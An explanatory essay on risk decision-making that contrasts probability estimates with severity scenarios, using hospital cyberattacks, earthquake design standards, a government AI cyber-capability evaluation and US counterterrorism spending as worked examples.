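# Which risk decisions need probability estimates, and which a severity scenario can settle

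## What do a probability estimate and a severity scenario each tell a decision-maker?

People who plan for rare and severe harm, such as earthquake engineers, counterterrorism officials and companies that build advanced AI systems, use both probability estimates and severity scenarios. A probability estimate (or likelihood) is a number or range for how likely an event is in a stated period. A severity scenario is a description of one harmful event, detailed enough to work out its consequences, with no probability attached. Some of their decisions need the estimate, and for others the scenario is enough.

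Suppose a cyberattack shuts every hospital in a region for three days. A health official might ask whether doctors elsewhere could care for the region's patients, and whether to buy a backup system that would keep the hospitals running.

To answer the question about patients, the official assumes the attack has happened and counts the patients who would have nowhere to go. In a made-up example, the region's hospitals normally receive 300 emergency patients a day, and hospitals outside the region could take an extra 200 a day. That leaves 100 patients a day, or 300 over the three days, with nowhere to go. The shortfall is the same whether the attack has a one in ten or a one in ten thousand chance of happening this year. This is a sufficiency test, which checks whether a capacity or safeguard would be enough if a given scenario happened.

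The decision about the backup system, by contrast, depends on how likely the attack is. Suppose the system costs $2 million a year and would avert $50 million of harm in such an attack. If the attack has a one in ten chance each year, the system averts $5 million of harm a year on average and is well worth buying. If the chance is one in a thousand, it averts only $50,000 a year and is not. The break-even probability is 4 per cent a year, and the official can't learn from a description of the three days, however detailed, whether the region's risk is above or below that.

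Real attacks supply some evidence on the patients. In October 2026 the University of New Mexico's health system, which runs the state's only trauma centre for the most serious injuries, turned ambulances away, and two other health systems took extra patients (Associated Press, *A cybersecurity issue forces a major New Mexico hospital to divert patients*, 2026). That diversion lasted only two hours (EMS1, *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances*, 2026), so it was a mild test. In early December a 25-bed New Hampshire hospital was still sending every ambulance elsewhere after more than three weeks. By then a larger hospital nearby was asking ambulance crews to take less urgent patients to other places (Keene Sentinel, *As Monadnock hospital grapples with ambulance diversion, Cheshire Medical feels the strain*, 2026).

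*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, linked a database of ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment) to US Medicare claims. Neighbouring hospitals absorbed most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals could not take, and the researchers found no rise in deaths among the neighbours' own patients. Among patients already in an attacked hospital, in-hospital mortality rose by 34 to 38 per cent, according to the published abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). A planner who counts only diverted ambulances would miss these patients. The finding about neighbouring hospitals does not carry over to the regional scenario, because there the nearest neighbours are shut too.

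### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Many risk analysts start from a definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, put forward. To analyse a risk, they wrote, is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? The answers for one scenario form a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

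R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here s is the scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. In a footnote, they removed p and called the remaining set of scenario and damage pairs a hazard. A severity scenario is one of those pairs once someone has worked out its consequences.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, rather than use the common formula of probability *times* consequence. The hospital case shows why. Multiplying gives the same average, three patients a year, for an attack with a 1 per cent chance of leaving 300 patients without care and an attack with a 50 per cent chance of leaving six. Fifty spare places would be enough for every patient in the smaller attack but only a sixth of those in the larger one. An official who receives only the average cannot tell which attack to prepare for.

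They also responded to critics of a well-known reactor safety study, who had objected that the list of things that can go wrong is endless, so any analysis leaves some out. They added a category called "other" and gave it a probability, using the evidence that nothing in that category has happened yet. This evidence is weak, but only someone working with probabilities can take this approach, since nobody can test a hospital plan against an event that nobody has described.

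### One event, or all of them

In a deterministic analysis, engineers choose one event and work out what would follow if it happened. The term "deterministic" does not mean that the event will happen. In a probabilistic analysis, they consider every event that could cause the damage, weight each by how often they expect it, and calculate a probability, such as the chance that the ground under a building will shake harder than a given level in the next fifty years.

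McGuire (2001), in *Deterministic vs. probabilistic earthquake hazards and risks*, sorted earthquake decisions by which analysis should lead. He chose probabilistic analysis for insurance and the design strength of buildings. For emergency response training and plans, he chose deterministic analysis because planners need one given earthquake against which to check communications, response times and medical staff. He also reasoned that response planning takes too much work to repeat for many earthquakes.

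McGuire illustrates a design decision with 1,000 cities in the middle of a tectonic plate, each of which can expect its worst earthquake about once in 10,000 years. Over fifty years, a typical design life, about five of the cities will suffer that earthquake. But any one building has only a 0.005 chance of experiencing it, and McGuire concluded that strengthening every structure in all 1,000 cities would not be cost-effective. Designers more usually choose the level of shaking that comes once in 475 years, which has roughly a one in ten chance of being exceeded during a building's lifetime. In places like California, the same standard can already amount to designing for the biggest earthquake on the nearest fault, because the largest earthquakes there are more frequent and may recur every 100 to 300 years.

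McGuire also offered the rule of thumb that the more quantitative a decision is, the more it calls for probabilities. This seems a weaker guide than his examples, because counting hospital places is quantitative but doesn't require estimating how likely an attack is.

He did not think the two methods exclude each other. A probabilistic model may pick the earthquake that a response exercise then takes as given. People can also judge likelihood without using numbers. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, distinguish the worst case that is physically possible, "regardless of likelihood", from the worst *credible* case, the worst that people consider plausible. Anyone who rejects a scenario as not credible has therefore made a rough probability judgement.

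### Three numbers that look alike

McGlave and colleagues counted 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, roughly 4 per cent of the country's hospitals, or about 0.7 per cent a year on average. An insurer covering hundreds of hospitals could use that frequency as a starting point for premiums if the coming years resemble the counted ones, but they may not, because attacks grew more common over the period. The count also includes attacks of every size, many of which disrupted little or nothing, so 0.7 per cent is not a hospital's yearly chance of a three-day shutdown. It is an even worse estimate of the chance that a whole region's hospitals shut down.

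Cyber risk figures depend heavily on what someone chose to count. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) cites a report of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, and a security company's figure of 264,000 alerts at UK healthcare providers in five months.

A judged probability is a degree of belief about an event that has no record of past cases to count. Kaplan and Garrick called this "probability" and kept "frequency" for counting. They measured belief by comparing it with a blind draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If you are exactly as confident that your horse will win as you are that the coupon drawn will be numbered 632 or less, your probability for the horse is 0.632. The number depends on what the person making the judgment knows. They mention a man in Los Angeles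 who would have called his mailbox perfectly safe because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it.

The official deciding whether to buy the backup system has no past regional shutdowns to count, so the only probability available is one based on judgement. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that with too little data, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". That seems right when the decision depends on likelihood, but the estimate may still be poor, and an honest one will often be a wide range. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommended that the analyst show this width by drawing a curve of belief over the possible true frequencies. Even a wide range can settle a purchase if all of it lies on one side of the break-even figure.

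A conditional rate is how often something happens once certain conditions hold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That rate is conditional on the test setup, in which the testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, nobody was defending, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

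The 3 in 10 result applies only once someone with such a model is inside a network that weak, so it is not a 30 per cent chance of anything happening next year. To get a yearly chance, an analyst would have to multiply it by the chance that someone with such a model gets inside during the year. If that chance is one in a hundred, the yearly chance is 0.3 per cent, and if it is one in two, 15 per cent. The test provides no evidence about which is closer.

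Ten runs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent. The rate also applies only to the version tested. About a month later, a newer checkpoint of the same model finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

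The 3 in 10 result can support a sufficiency test on a similar network. A hospital whose systems resemble the simulated ones, with no active defence and an intruder already inside, should not count on those systems to withstand an attack. AISI drew a similarly limited conclusion. It found that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but that the tests could not show whether it would get through good defences.

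### Why attackers are harder to predict than earthquakes

Earthquake probabilities are based on records and physics. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) rated the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes as near the state of the art. Even mature assessments can still be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. Instruments may have measured a river for only 50 to 100 years, so hydrologists infer older floods from traces in the landscape. But no one chooses where an earthquake strikes, and strengthening a city's buildings does not shift the earthquake elsewhere.

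Ransomware attackers choose their targets. McGlave and colleagues point to documents showing that the ransomware group Trickbot deliberately went after health care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Experts told Lyngaas (2026, *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi*) that hospitals make attractive victims because their executives are under pressure to restore critical care quickly. New attackers also appear, such as the gang that claimed the New Mexico attack (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*). There was little past record from which to estimate how often that gang would strike.

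Attackers also react to defences, and when they do, a formula that the Department of Homeland Security had been using gives wrong results. The formula is risk = T × V × C, where T (threat) is the chance of an attack, V (vulnerability) the chance that it succeeds, and C the consequences. Suppose two regions each face 0.05 attacks a year, and 80 per cent of attacks succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.04 a year in each region, or 0.08 in total. One region then buys defences that cut the success rate there to 20 per cent. If the attackers carry on as before, the total falls to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If they all switch to the other region, it faces 0.10 attacks a year, of which 80 per cent succeed, so the total is 0.08 again. The defended region has then gained more than the formula predicted, without any gain for the country as a whole.

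The National Research Council concluded that multiplying the three factors is not an adequate way to estimate terrorism risk, because the factors depend on one another and a change in one feeds back into the others. It said analysts could, in principle, estimate probabilities that capture the dependence, but that the feedback was harder to capture. It was also wary of asking experts to estimate the probability of attacks that nobody has yet seen.

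The contrast with nature is only partial, because people's reactions also affect natural risks. Better flood protection, for example, can draw new building onto the flood plain, which raises the damage when a flood gets through. Criminals who attack dozens of hospitals also leave a record that is useful for broad averages. A single determined group with a single target leaves almost nothing to count, which is one reason experts dispute the probability of bioterrorism. Attackers' choices limit scenarios too, because a hospital can pass a test against the attack its planners wrote down and then face a different one.

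AI adds two cases, misuse and loss of control. AI misuse means people using an AI system to do harm, such as carrying out the hospital attack, so it involves an attacker who chooses and reacts. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily regain it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a lack of relevant historical data hinders attempts to measure the risk of loss of control. A safeguard is any measure that prevents misuse, theft or uncontrolled action of a system, or limits the harm.

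Some AI developers have also set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability at which they commit to extra safeguards or limits. Tests like AISI's can help show whether a model has reached a threshold, but they produce a conditional rate, whereas safety standards define the level of risk as a combination of severity and likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues say it is an open problem how far decisions about risk can rely on capability tests.

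## How can you tell whether a decision depends on likelihood?

A decision depends on likelihood if the best option changes as the probability varies across its credible range. The choice then depends on whether the true probability is above or below the point where the best option changes. If the same option is best across the whole range, the decision-maker can go ahead without a better estimate.

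The test starts with identifying the options, because a probability can't affect a choice until the options are known. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) similarly advises regulators to identify possible regulations early, so that they can see which uncertainties surround the consequences and plan how to assess them.

HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, has civil servants run the same kind of test on spending proposals. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through a fictional scheme to improve a public service, whose benefits to society exceed its costs by £582,000 on the central forecast. If equipment costs 20 per cent more than forecast, the surplus falls to £507,000, and if it costs 40 per cent more, to £432,000. The scheme is worth having in each case, so officials can approve it without a better forecast of equipment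 costs. The guidance also shows how to calculate a "switching value", the figure at which an option stops being value for money. The scheme's initial investment is £2 million and the switching value is £2.582 million, so the investment could cost 29 per cent more before the surplus disappeared.

### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is a switching value for likelihood. Suppose a measure costs C a year, the event would cause a loss L, and the measure would avert a fraction e of that loss (its effectiveness). If the event has a probability p each year, the measure averts p × L × e a year on average. It is worth its cost when that exceeds C. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

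p* = C / (L × e)

Suppose a measure costs $50 million a year and is 50 per cent effective against an event that would cause a $20 billion loss. It would avert $10 billion if the event happened, so p* is 0.5 per cent a year, or once in 200 years.

If experts put the probability between 1 and 5 per cent a year, even their lowest estimate is double the break-even probability. The measure averts average losses of $100 million a year at 1 per cent and $500 million at 5 per cent, so it is worth buying whichever expert is right. If their estimates run from 0.01 to 5 per cent, the average benefit could be anywhere from $1 million to $500 million a year, and whether to buy the measure depends on which estimate is right.

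An official in that position can still decide, but has to judge how much to trust each end of the range. Suppose some experts say 0.01 per cent, others say 5 per cent, and the official thinks there is a one in ten chance that the high figure is right. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.509 per cent, which is just above the break-even. So the official should buy the measure despite being 90 per cent sure that the event is too unlikely to justify it. This assumes the official cares only about average losses. Someone who would pay extra to avoid a $20 billion disaster would buy it with even less confidence in the high figure.

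A better estimate is worth paying for only if it could fall on the other side of p*. When the range is 1 to 5 per cent, no figure in it would change the purchase decision, so a study of the probability is worth nothing for this decision, though an insurer setting a premium might want one. If a study showed the official with the divided experts for certain which figure was right, there would be a one in ten chance of learning that the measure has a net benefit of $450 million a year, and otherwise the official would not buy it. That is worth $45 million on average, compared with about $1 million from buying the measure without the study, so the study would be worth up to about $44 million for a single year's decision. Real studies are worth less because they are rarely that conclusive.

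The break-even figure is uncertain if the cost, loss or effectiveness is. If the measure might avert anything from 10 to 80 per cent of the loss, p* could be anywhere from 2.5 down to 0.3 per cent a year, and the experts' estimate of 1 to 5 per cent no longer settles the decision. A trial of the measure might then help more than another forecast of the event.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising proposals, includes in the loss both the harm when a risk materialises and the cost of putting things right afterwards. Officials weigh reductions in both against the cost of prevention. The guide also warns that there is generally no monetary value for effects on national security. In such cases an official can calculate how much avoiding the harm would have to be worth to justify the measure. At a 1 per cent yearly chance and 50 per cent effectiveness,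 the $50 million measure is worth buying if avoiding the whole harm is worth more than $10 billion, which someone still has to judge.

The result also depends on which options the official considers. Suppose a stronger measure costs $200 million a year and averts 80 per cent of the loss. The table shows the yearly cost of each option plus the average loss that would remain.

| Option | 0.1% chance a year | 1% chance a year | 4% chance a year |
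|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $20m | $200m | $800m |
| $50m measure | $60m | $150m | $450m |
| $200m measure | $204m | $240m | $360m |

Doing nothing is cheapest if the probability is below 0.5 per cent, the $50 million measure is cheapest between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent, and the $200 million measure is cheapest above that. So if experts put the probability between 1 and 5 per cent, the official can tell that she should buy one of the measures, but not which one.

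### When the probability drops out

A decision doesn't depend on likelihood if, for example, one option dominates, meaning that it does at least as well as the alternatives whatever happens and better in at least one situation. Suppose the hospitals' $2 million backup system also prevented everyday computer failures that cost them $3 million a year. It would pay for itself in a year without an attack and save far more in a year with one, so the official wouldn't need to estimate the chance of an attack. Protective measures rarely dominate, because most cost money in years when nothing happens.

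Dominance can also mislead when the choice itself changes the probability. Suppose a hospital could spend $1 million on a visible security operation that deters attackers but does nothing to limit the damage from an attack. The operation's only benefit is to make an attack less likely. If we compare the options first assuming an attack and then assuming none, the hospital looks $1 million better off without the operation in both cases, but this comparison leaves out the deterrence. The same reasoning would be sound for a measure that did nothing to limit earthquake damage, because the hospital can't make an earthquake less likely.

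When the official asks a factual question about a given scenario, such as whether capacity would meet demand, the answer also doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is. It may still depend on other probabilities. If nobody knows how many off-duty doctors would answer a call for help, the best available answer might be that the hospitals would cope nine times in ten. That is a conditional rate, like the one from AISI's simulated attack. The chance of the event matters again when someone proposes paying for more capacity.

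In other cases, a rule already sets the scenario. For example, US chemical plants have to analyse a worst-case release. *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, guidance from South Carolina's environmental regulator (SCDHEC), explains that the operator bases the scenario on the greatest amount held in a single vessel or pipe, allowing for administrative controls such as a limit on how full a tank may be. The operator can also count passive protection, such as a wall around a tank, which no person or device has to activate.

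The operator does not have to estimate how likely the largest tank is to empty, but the rule-makers judged which accidents were likely enough to plan for, whether or not they put a number on it. They chose the failure of one tank and counted only passive protection. They could have required operators to plan for two tanks failing together, or let them count automatic shut-off valves as protection. Engineers who design for the shaking that comes once in 475 years rely on a rule-maker's judgement in the same way, and so do guards at a nuclear site who train against an attacker that the regulator has specified. If double failures become more common, the rule-maker has to judge the likelihood again, because every plant can keep meeting the single-tank rule while the danger grows.

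### What a pass covers

A failed sufficiency test gives a stronger result than a passed one. In the hospital example, 100 patients a day had nowhere to go. That gap would be at least as large in any shutdown that differed only in having more patients who need care, so planners can know the hospitals would fail in those shutdowns without testing them.

If the region arranges 100 more places a day and passes, the pass covers a three-day shutdown with 300 emergency patients a day, and any shutdown that is shorter or has fewer patients of the same kinds. It does not cover a ten-day shutdown, which would exhaust staff. It also does not cover a factory fire that sends in 50 people with severe burns if only 20 of the places can treat burns.

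Planners can make a pass cover more by looking for a bounding scenario, one at least as demanding as every other scenario in a defined class. At a chemical plant, an analysis of the largest tank also covers smaller tanks of the same substance in the same spot. A smaller tank could still do more harm if it held something more poisonous or stood closer to a school. The rules that SCDHEC describes partly allow for this by requiring plants in the stricter programme categories to analyse one toxic and one flammable release, and more if another process could affect different people or places. When scenarios are demanding in different ways, one may not bound the rest, and planners then need several.

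Even after engineers choose the largest earthquake on the nearest fault as their scenario, they have to decide how much of the possible shaking to design for, which is a judgement about probability within the scenario. Earthquakes of the same size and distance don't all shake the ground equally hard. McGuire calculated the range of shaking at a site in Oakland, California, for a magnitude 7.1 earthquake 0.3 kilometres away. Half of such earthquakes would exceed the median, so a building that can withstand only the median shaking might fail in half of them. Shaking that comes once in 475 years at the site is close to a level that 84 per cent of them would stay below.

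A safeguard that works only some of the time can also pass a test by chance. One failure shows that it can fail, but ten successes in ten trials are still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of about a quarter.

A failed exercise can also mislead planners if it left out help that would arrive in a real disaster, such as army medics. Planners learn very little from an exercise that everyone finds easy, so McGuire wanted the earthquake in an exercise to be demanding enough to "reveal deficiencies" in the response. Whether to fix a deficiency is a separate decision with its own break-even probability.

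### Minimax regret

Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when people facing a rare disaster cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would yield them. Cost-benefit analysis has been at the core of US federal rulemaking since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes deep uncertainty as the method's major blind spot, especially for climate tipping points that could lead to disaster. It adds that decision science has no consensus method for analysing such catastrophes.

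Minimax regret is one rule that needs no probabilities. Regret here means how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in hindsight. The decision-maker works out the largest regret that each option could bring and picks the option for which that figure is smallest. For the $50 million measure, the regrets in a single year are:

| Choice | Event happens | Event does not happen | Largest regret |
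|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the measure | $0 | $50m | $50m |
| Do not buy it | $9.95bn | $0 | $9.95bn |

Following the rule means buying even if the event has a one in a trillion chance of happening, because the calculation doesn't include its probability.

This looks like reasonable caution for one measure, but there may be many possible disasters. Suppose an official has a list of 200 such scenarios, each with its own $50 million measure. Applied to each scenario separately, the rule recommends every measure, however likely or unlikely the events are, at a total cost of $10 billion a year. If each event has a 1 per cent yearly chance, the measures avert an average of $20 billion in losses a year, twice their cost. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance, they avert $200 million, or two cents for every dollar spent.

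The advice also changes with how the official frames the choice. Suppose the official considers all 200 measures together and assumes that at most one of the events can happen in any year. The largest possible regret from buying every measure is $10 billion, which occurs if nothing happens. The largest possible regret is $9.95 billion from buying none and at least $10 billion from buying only some. Under the rule, the official should now buy nothing. If the official allows for two events in the same year, however unlikely, the official should again buy everything.

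Keeping only credible scenarios on the list would shorten it, but deciding which scenarios are credible requires a judgement about likelihood. Minimax regret seems most useful for a few cheap measures against very large losses, where little is lost by being wrong. It is a poor way to decide how many disasters to protect against.

### Is "the more quantitative the decision" the right rule?

The rule of thumb that McGuire offered is a different way to tell which decisions need probabilities. He applied it to eight kinds of earthquake decision:

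| Decision | How quantitative | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Design strength of new buildings; strengthening of old ones; insurance | Highly | Probabilistic |
| Design of industrial systems with backups | Could be either | Both |
| Emergency response training and plans; plans for recovery after an earthquake; local plans for long-term recovery | Mostly qualitative | Deterministic |
| Regional plans for long-term recovery | Mostly quantitative | Probabilistic |

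Most of these classifications look right, but the amount of calculation doesn't seem to be the reason. Engineers who set a design strength need to know how often strong shaking happens because they are deciding how much to spend on protection, and every increase in strength costs more.

The same reasoning explains why McGuire would not strengthen every building in his 1,000 cities against the 10,000-year earthquake. Each building has a 0.005 chance of being hit, so strengthening it is worth the money only if that would avert a loss at least 200 times the cost. The ratio is the same for all the cities together, because all 1,000 would pay for stronger buildings and only about five would be hit.

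A national rescue team is different because it can travel to any city. If the earthquakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 cities is hit within fifty years is over 99 per cent. So a country might sensibly train a team to respond to this earthquake even if it decides not to build for it in any one city.

McGuire noticed that a scenario can be improbable in each city but likely somewhere in the region, and he wrote that regional assessments often benefit most from deterministic scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with his table, which assigns regional recovery plans to probabilistic analysis. The sensitivity test can show which approach a regional decision needs. A regional authority needs only the scenario to find out whether it could rehouse the people of one ruined city. If it is dividing a recovery fund between cities before an earthquake, it also needs to know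 which cities are more likely to be hit.

Insurers face two questions as well. They need probabilities to set a premium, but McGuire noted that they also find it useful to identify a "maximum foreseeable loss", the worst event by some stated criterion. Both questions are highly quantitative, but the second, whether the insurer could pay that loss, is a sufficiency test.

Industrial systems appear under both approaches for a similar reason. For a complex threatened by shaking from many faults, McGuire would use probabilistic analysis to combine the hazard from each fault. For a pipeline that crosses an active fault, he would examine what happens to the pipeline when the fault moves.

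Both decisions in McGuire's Oakland example are quantitative. For a bridge that will stand for fifty years, he recommended designing for the 475-year shaking, which gives 84 per cent confidence that it should survive the largest earthquake on the fault. For an older structure with twenty years left, he thought owners might accept the 100-year shaking, knowing that the worst-case earthquake would exceed it and had a 20 per cent chance of happening in that time. The worst-case earthquake is the same for both structures, so its severity can't explain why he would treat them differently. The difference is that the older structure is exposed to it for less time.

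A decision can also depend on likelihood without any calculation. A mayor with one day for staff training might have to choose between a flood exercise and an earthquake exercise. If the two disasters would be about equally bad and the training equally helpful, the sensible choice is the exercise for the likelier disaster. McGuire's rule is therefore a useful first guess, but a better test is whether a different probability would change the choice.

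Other earthquake specialists disagree with McGuire about where deterministic analysis belongs. *Deterministic versus probabilistic seismic hazard analysis for critical structures* (Krinitzsky, 1995) argued for using it in critical projects, which it defined by the consequences of failure. The break-even formula shows when severity can settle a decision. Suppose $5 million a year would fully protect a dam whose failure would cause a $50 billion loss. The break-even probability is 0.01 per cent a year, and if every credible expert puts the chance of failure above that, the owner can go ahead without a better estimate. But if the chance were one in ten million, the protection would avert an average loss of only $5,000 a year, far less than it costs. An owner who insists on protection anyway is following a standard that someone has set, as a chemical plant does.

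*Seismic hazard assessment issues and alternatives* goes further and argues that the physics and mathematics behind probabilistic earthquake analysis are invalid, so using it could make designs unsafe or needlessly cautious. It also acknowledges that the biggest drawback of the deterministic method concerns how often earthquakes happen. If the criticism is correct, engineers have a worse estimate of likelihood than they thought, but they still need one to decide how much to spend on a building that may never experience the earthquake.

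### How much analysis does the decision need?

An analyst who needs to consider likelihood can do so in more or less detail. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) describes six levels of treatment, numbered 0 to 5. The table pairs each level with the decisions it suits.

| Level | What the analyst produces | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards or ways a system can fail | Zero-risk policies, or cheap measures where the choice is clear |
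| 1 | The maximum loss, from worst-case assumptions | Decisions for which it is enough to know the worst possible loss |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound, meaning the worst conditions anyone can reasonably expect | Designs where the true worst case is unclear or too unlikely to be useful |
| 3 | A best estimate | Many cost-benefit comparisons |
| 4 | One probability distribution covering all the possible outcomes | Decisions that depend on the whole spread of outcomes |
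| 5 | A family of distributions that separates chance from lack of knowledge | Decisions about whether more research could narrow the uncertainty |

Paté-Cornell accepted that people often make sound decisions without quantifying uncertainty. A full analysis can be complex and costly, so she discussed when it is justified.

Levels 0 to 2 appear not to use probability, but level 2 depends on what someone considers reasonable to expect. That may not matter for a sufficiency test, because if planners overstate the number of patients and the hospitals still have room, the overstatement does no harm. It does matter when officials compare risks under a limited budget, because analysts may have been more cautious about one risk than another. Paté-Cornell pointed out that there's no theoretical reason for a ranking by plausible upper bounds to match a ranking by averages.

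At Level 1, someone can nearly always imagine a worse event than the one analyzed, such as a second attack during the recovery from the first. A "maximum" loss is therefore only a maximum if physics or a rule sets a limit, such as the capacity of a chlorine tank.

The sensitivity test can show which level is enough. When the experts' range for the $50 million measure was 1 to 5 per cent, the official needed only an agreed lower bound on the probability. More analysis could have narrowed the range but would not have changed the purchase. When the experts were divided between 0.01 and 5 per cent, the official had to decide how much weight to give each figure, and so needed at least a rough version of level 4. For an official who only wants the best result on average, the weighted average of the figures is enough.

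A best estimate at level 3 could have given the wrong answer in that case. The official thought 0.01 per cent was nine times as likely to be right as 5 per cent, so the most likely value was well below the break-even. The mean was above the break-even, because the small chance of a 5 per cent risk contributed nearly all of the expected loss. An analyst who reports a best estimate should therefore say whether it is a mean or a most likely value.

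Level 5 helps an official decide whether to pay for more research. Geologists can't predict the year of a city's next large earthquake, but they may be able to narrow down how often such earthquakes happen. If most of the uncertainty is about that frequency, and the credible values lie on both sides of the break-even point, the research could change the decision.

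## Is a protective measure worth its cost?

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, judge security spending by the same three figures as the break-even formula: how likely the harm is without the measure, how large the loss would be, and how much of the risk the measure removes. Their example is a dangerous bend in a road, where a warning sign makes crashes less likely and a crash barrier makes them less damaging. A detailed scenario of one crash gives the size of the loss but neither of the other two figures.

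In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) accused the US Department of Homeland Security of studying what attacks would do while largely ignoring how likely they were. In 2008, for example, a railway company complained that the department's transport security agency had written a rule for railways without weighing its cost against the low probability of an attack. Another critic pointed out that the agency had not estimated how much of the total risk the rule would remove. The agency replied that it had not tried to quantify this because "risk is dynamic". Changing risk is a good reason to use a range of probabilities, but without an estimate of the risk removed, the agency could not know whether the rule was worth its cost.

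### Working backwards from $75 billion a year

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) report that US spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion a year in the decade after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They leave out costs such as the time passengers spend in airport queues.

They assumed a loss for each kind of attack and a share of the risk that the new spending removed. Instead of starting from a probability of attack, they then calculated how many attacks a year would have to occur, with no security at all, for the spending to break even. They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public removed 45 per cent of the risk and the new spending another 50 per cent, leaving 5 per cent. The last column below uses that 5 per cent and assumes that security works by stopping attacks rather than by limiting their damage.

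| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks a year needed to break even | Attacks a year that would still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100m | 1,500 | 75 |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500m | 300 | 15 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5bn | 30 | 1.5 |
| 9/11 | $200bn | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1tn | 0.15 | 0.008 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5tn | 0.03 | 0.0015 |

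Mueller and Stewart found 54 cases in the twelve years after 9/11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. The attackers killed 19 people. If attacks like the Boston bombing were common enough to justify the security spending, about 15 a year should have got past the security measures, but only one did in twelve years. So preventing attacks of that size can't justify the spending unless security stops nearly all of them.

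The same twelve years are much weaker evidence about attacks as large as 9/11, because even at the break-even rate only one would succeed every 27 years. The longer record is more informative. At that rate, with only the older protection, an attack this large would have succeeded about every two and a half years, yet Mueller and Stewart note that no other terrorist attack, before or since, has done even a tenth as much damage. Anyone defending the spending on these grounds has to argue that the threat grew sharply around 2001.

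The record is almost no help in judging the risk of nuclear attacks. If a nuclear bomb would otherwise go off at Grand Central once every 33 years, and the new spending halved that risk, the spending would be worth $75 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart think terrorists are very unlikely to manage such an attack, and their verdict on the spending depends on that judgement.

The main figures also depend on the assumed losses. In their policy paper, Mueller and Stewart calculated that for the spending to be worth its cost, there would have to be 1,667 attacks a year like the failed 2010 car bomb in Times Square. That implies a loss of $100 million per attack, but their journal article estimated the damage from such a bomb at about $500 million. With the higher figure, and the policy paper's assumption that the new spending removes 45 per cent of the risk, 333 attacks a year would be enough.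 Both numbers are far above anything on record, so the conclusion about small attacks does not change.

A protective measure can be worth its cost even if the package it belongs to is not. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that removed 90 per cent of the risk, the spending would break even where one attack like 9/11 would otherwise happen every 60 years. If it removed half the risk, the figure would be every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart leave readers to decide whether that is plausible. They think hardened cockpit doors are worth the money. Air marshals and body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, but they think these measures hardly reduce the risk.

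### Deterrence, fear and larger attacks

One objection is that security measures deter attackers, so the plots that come to light understate the threat. Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined terrorist who avoids a guarded target can easily find an unguarded one. They also point out that few plots occurred in the months after 9/11, before most of the new security was in place. This seems a good answer to the claim that the new spending deterred hundreds of attacks. It is weaker against the claim that the spending deterred one very large attack, since a few months without one would be expected anyway.

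Others suspect that the government has stopped many plots in secret. Mueller and Stewart doubt it, because police tend to publicise their successes. When the journalist Dana Priest asked officials for examples of foiled plots that her newspaper could print, even in general terms, she received none.

Terrorism also frightens people more than most dangers. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual $6 million to $7 million. For 9/11, doubling the value lowers the break-even rate only from 0.75 attacks a year to 0.68, because deaths account for just $20 billion of the $200 billion loss.

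The loss would be much larger if it included the wars that followed 9/11. If an attack on that scale led to a war, bringing the total cost to $2 trillion, the spending would break even by preventing one such attack every 13 years. Mueller and Stewart answer that security spending did not replace war after 9/11, because the United States spent on security and also went to war. But preventing the next attack might still prevent another war.

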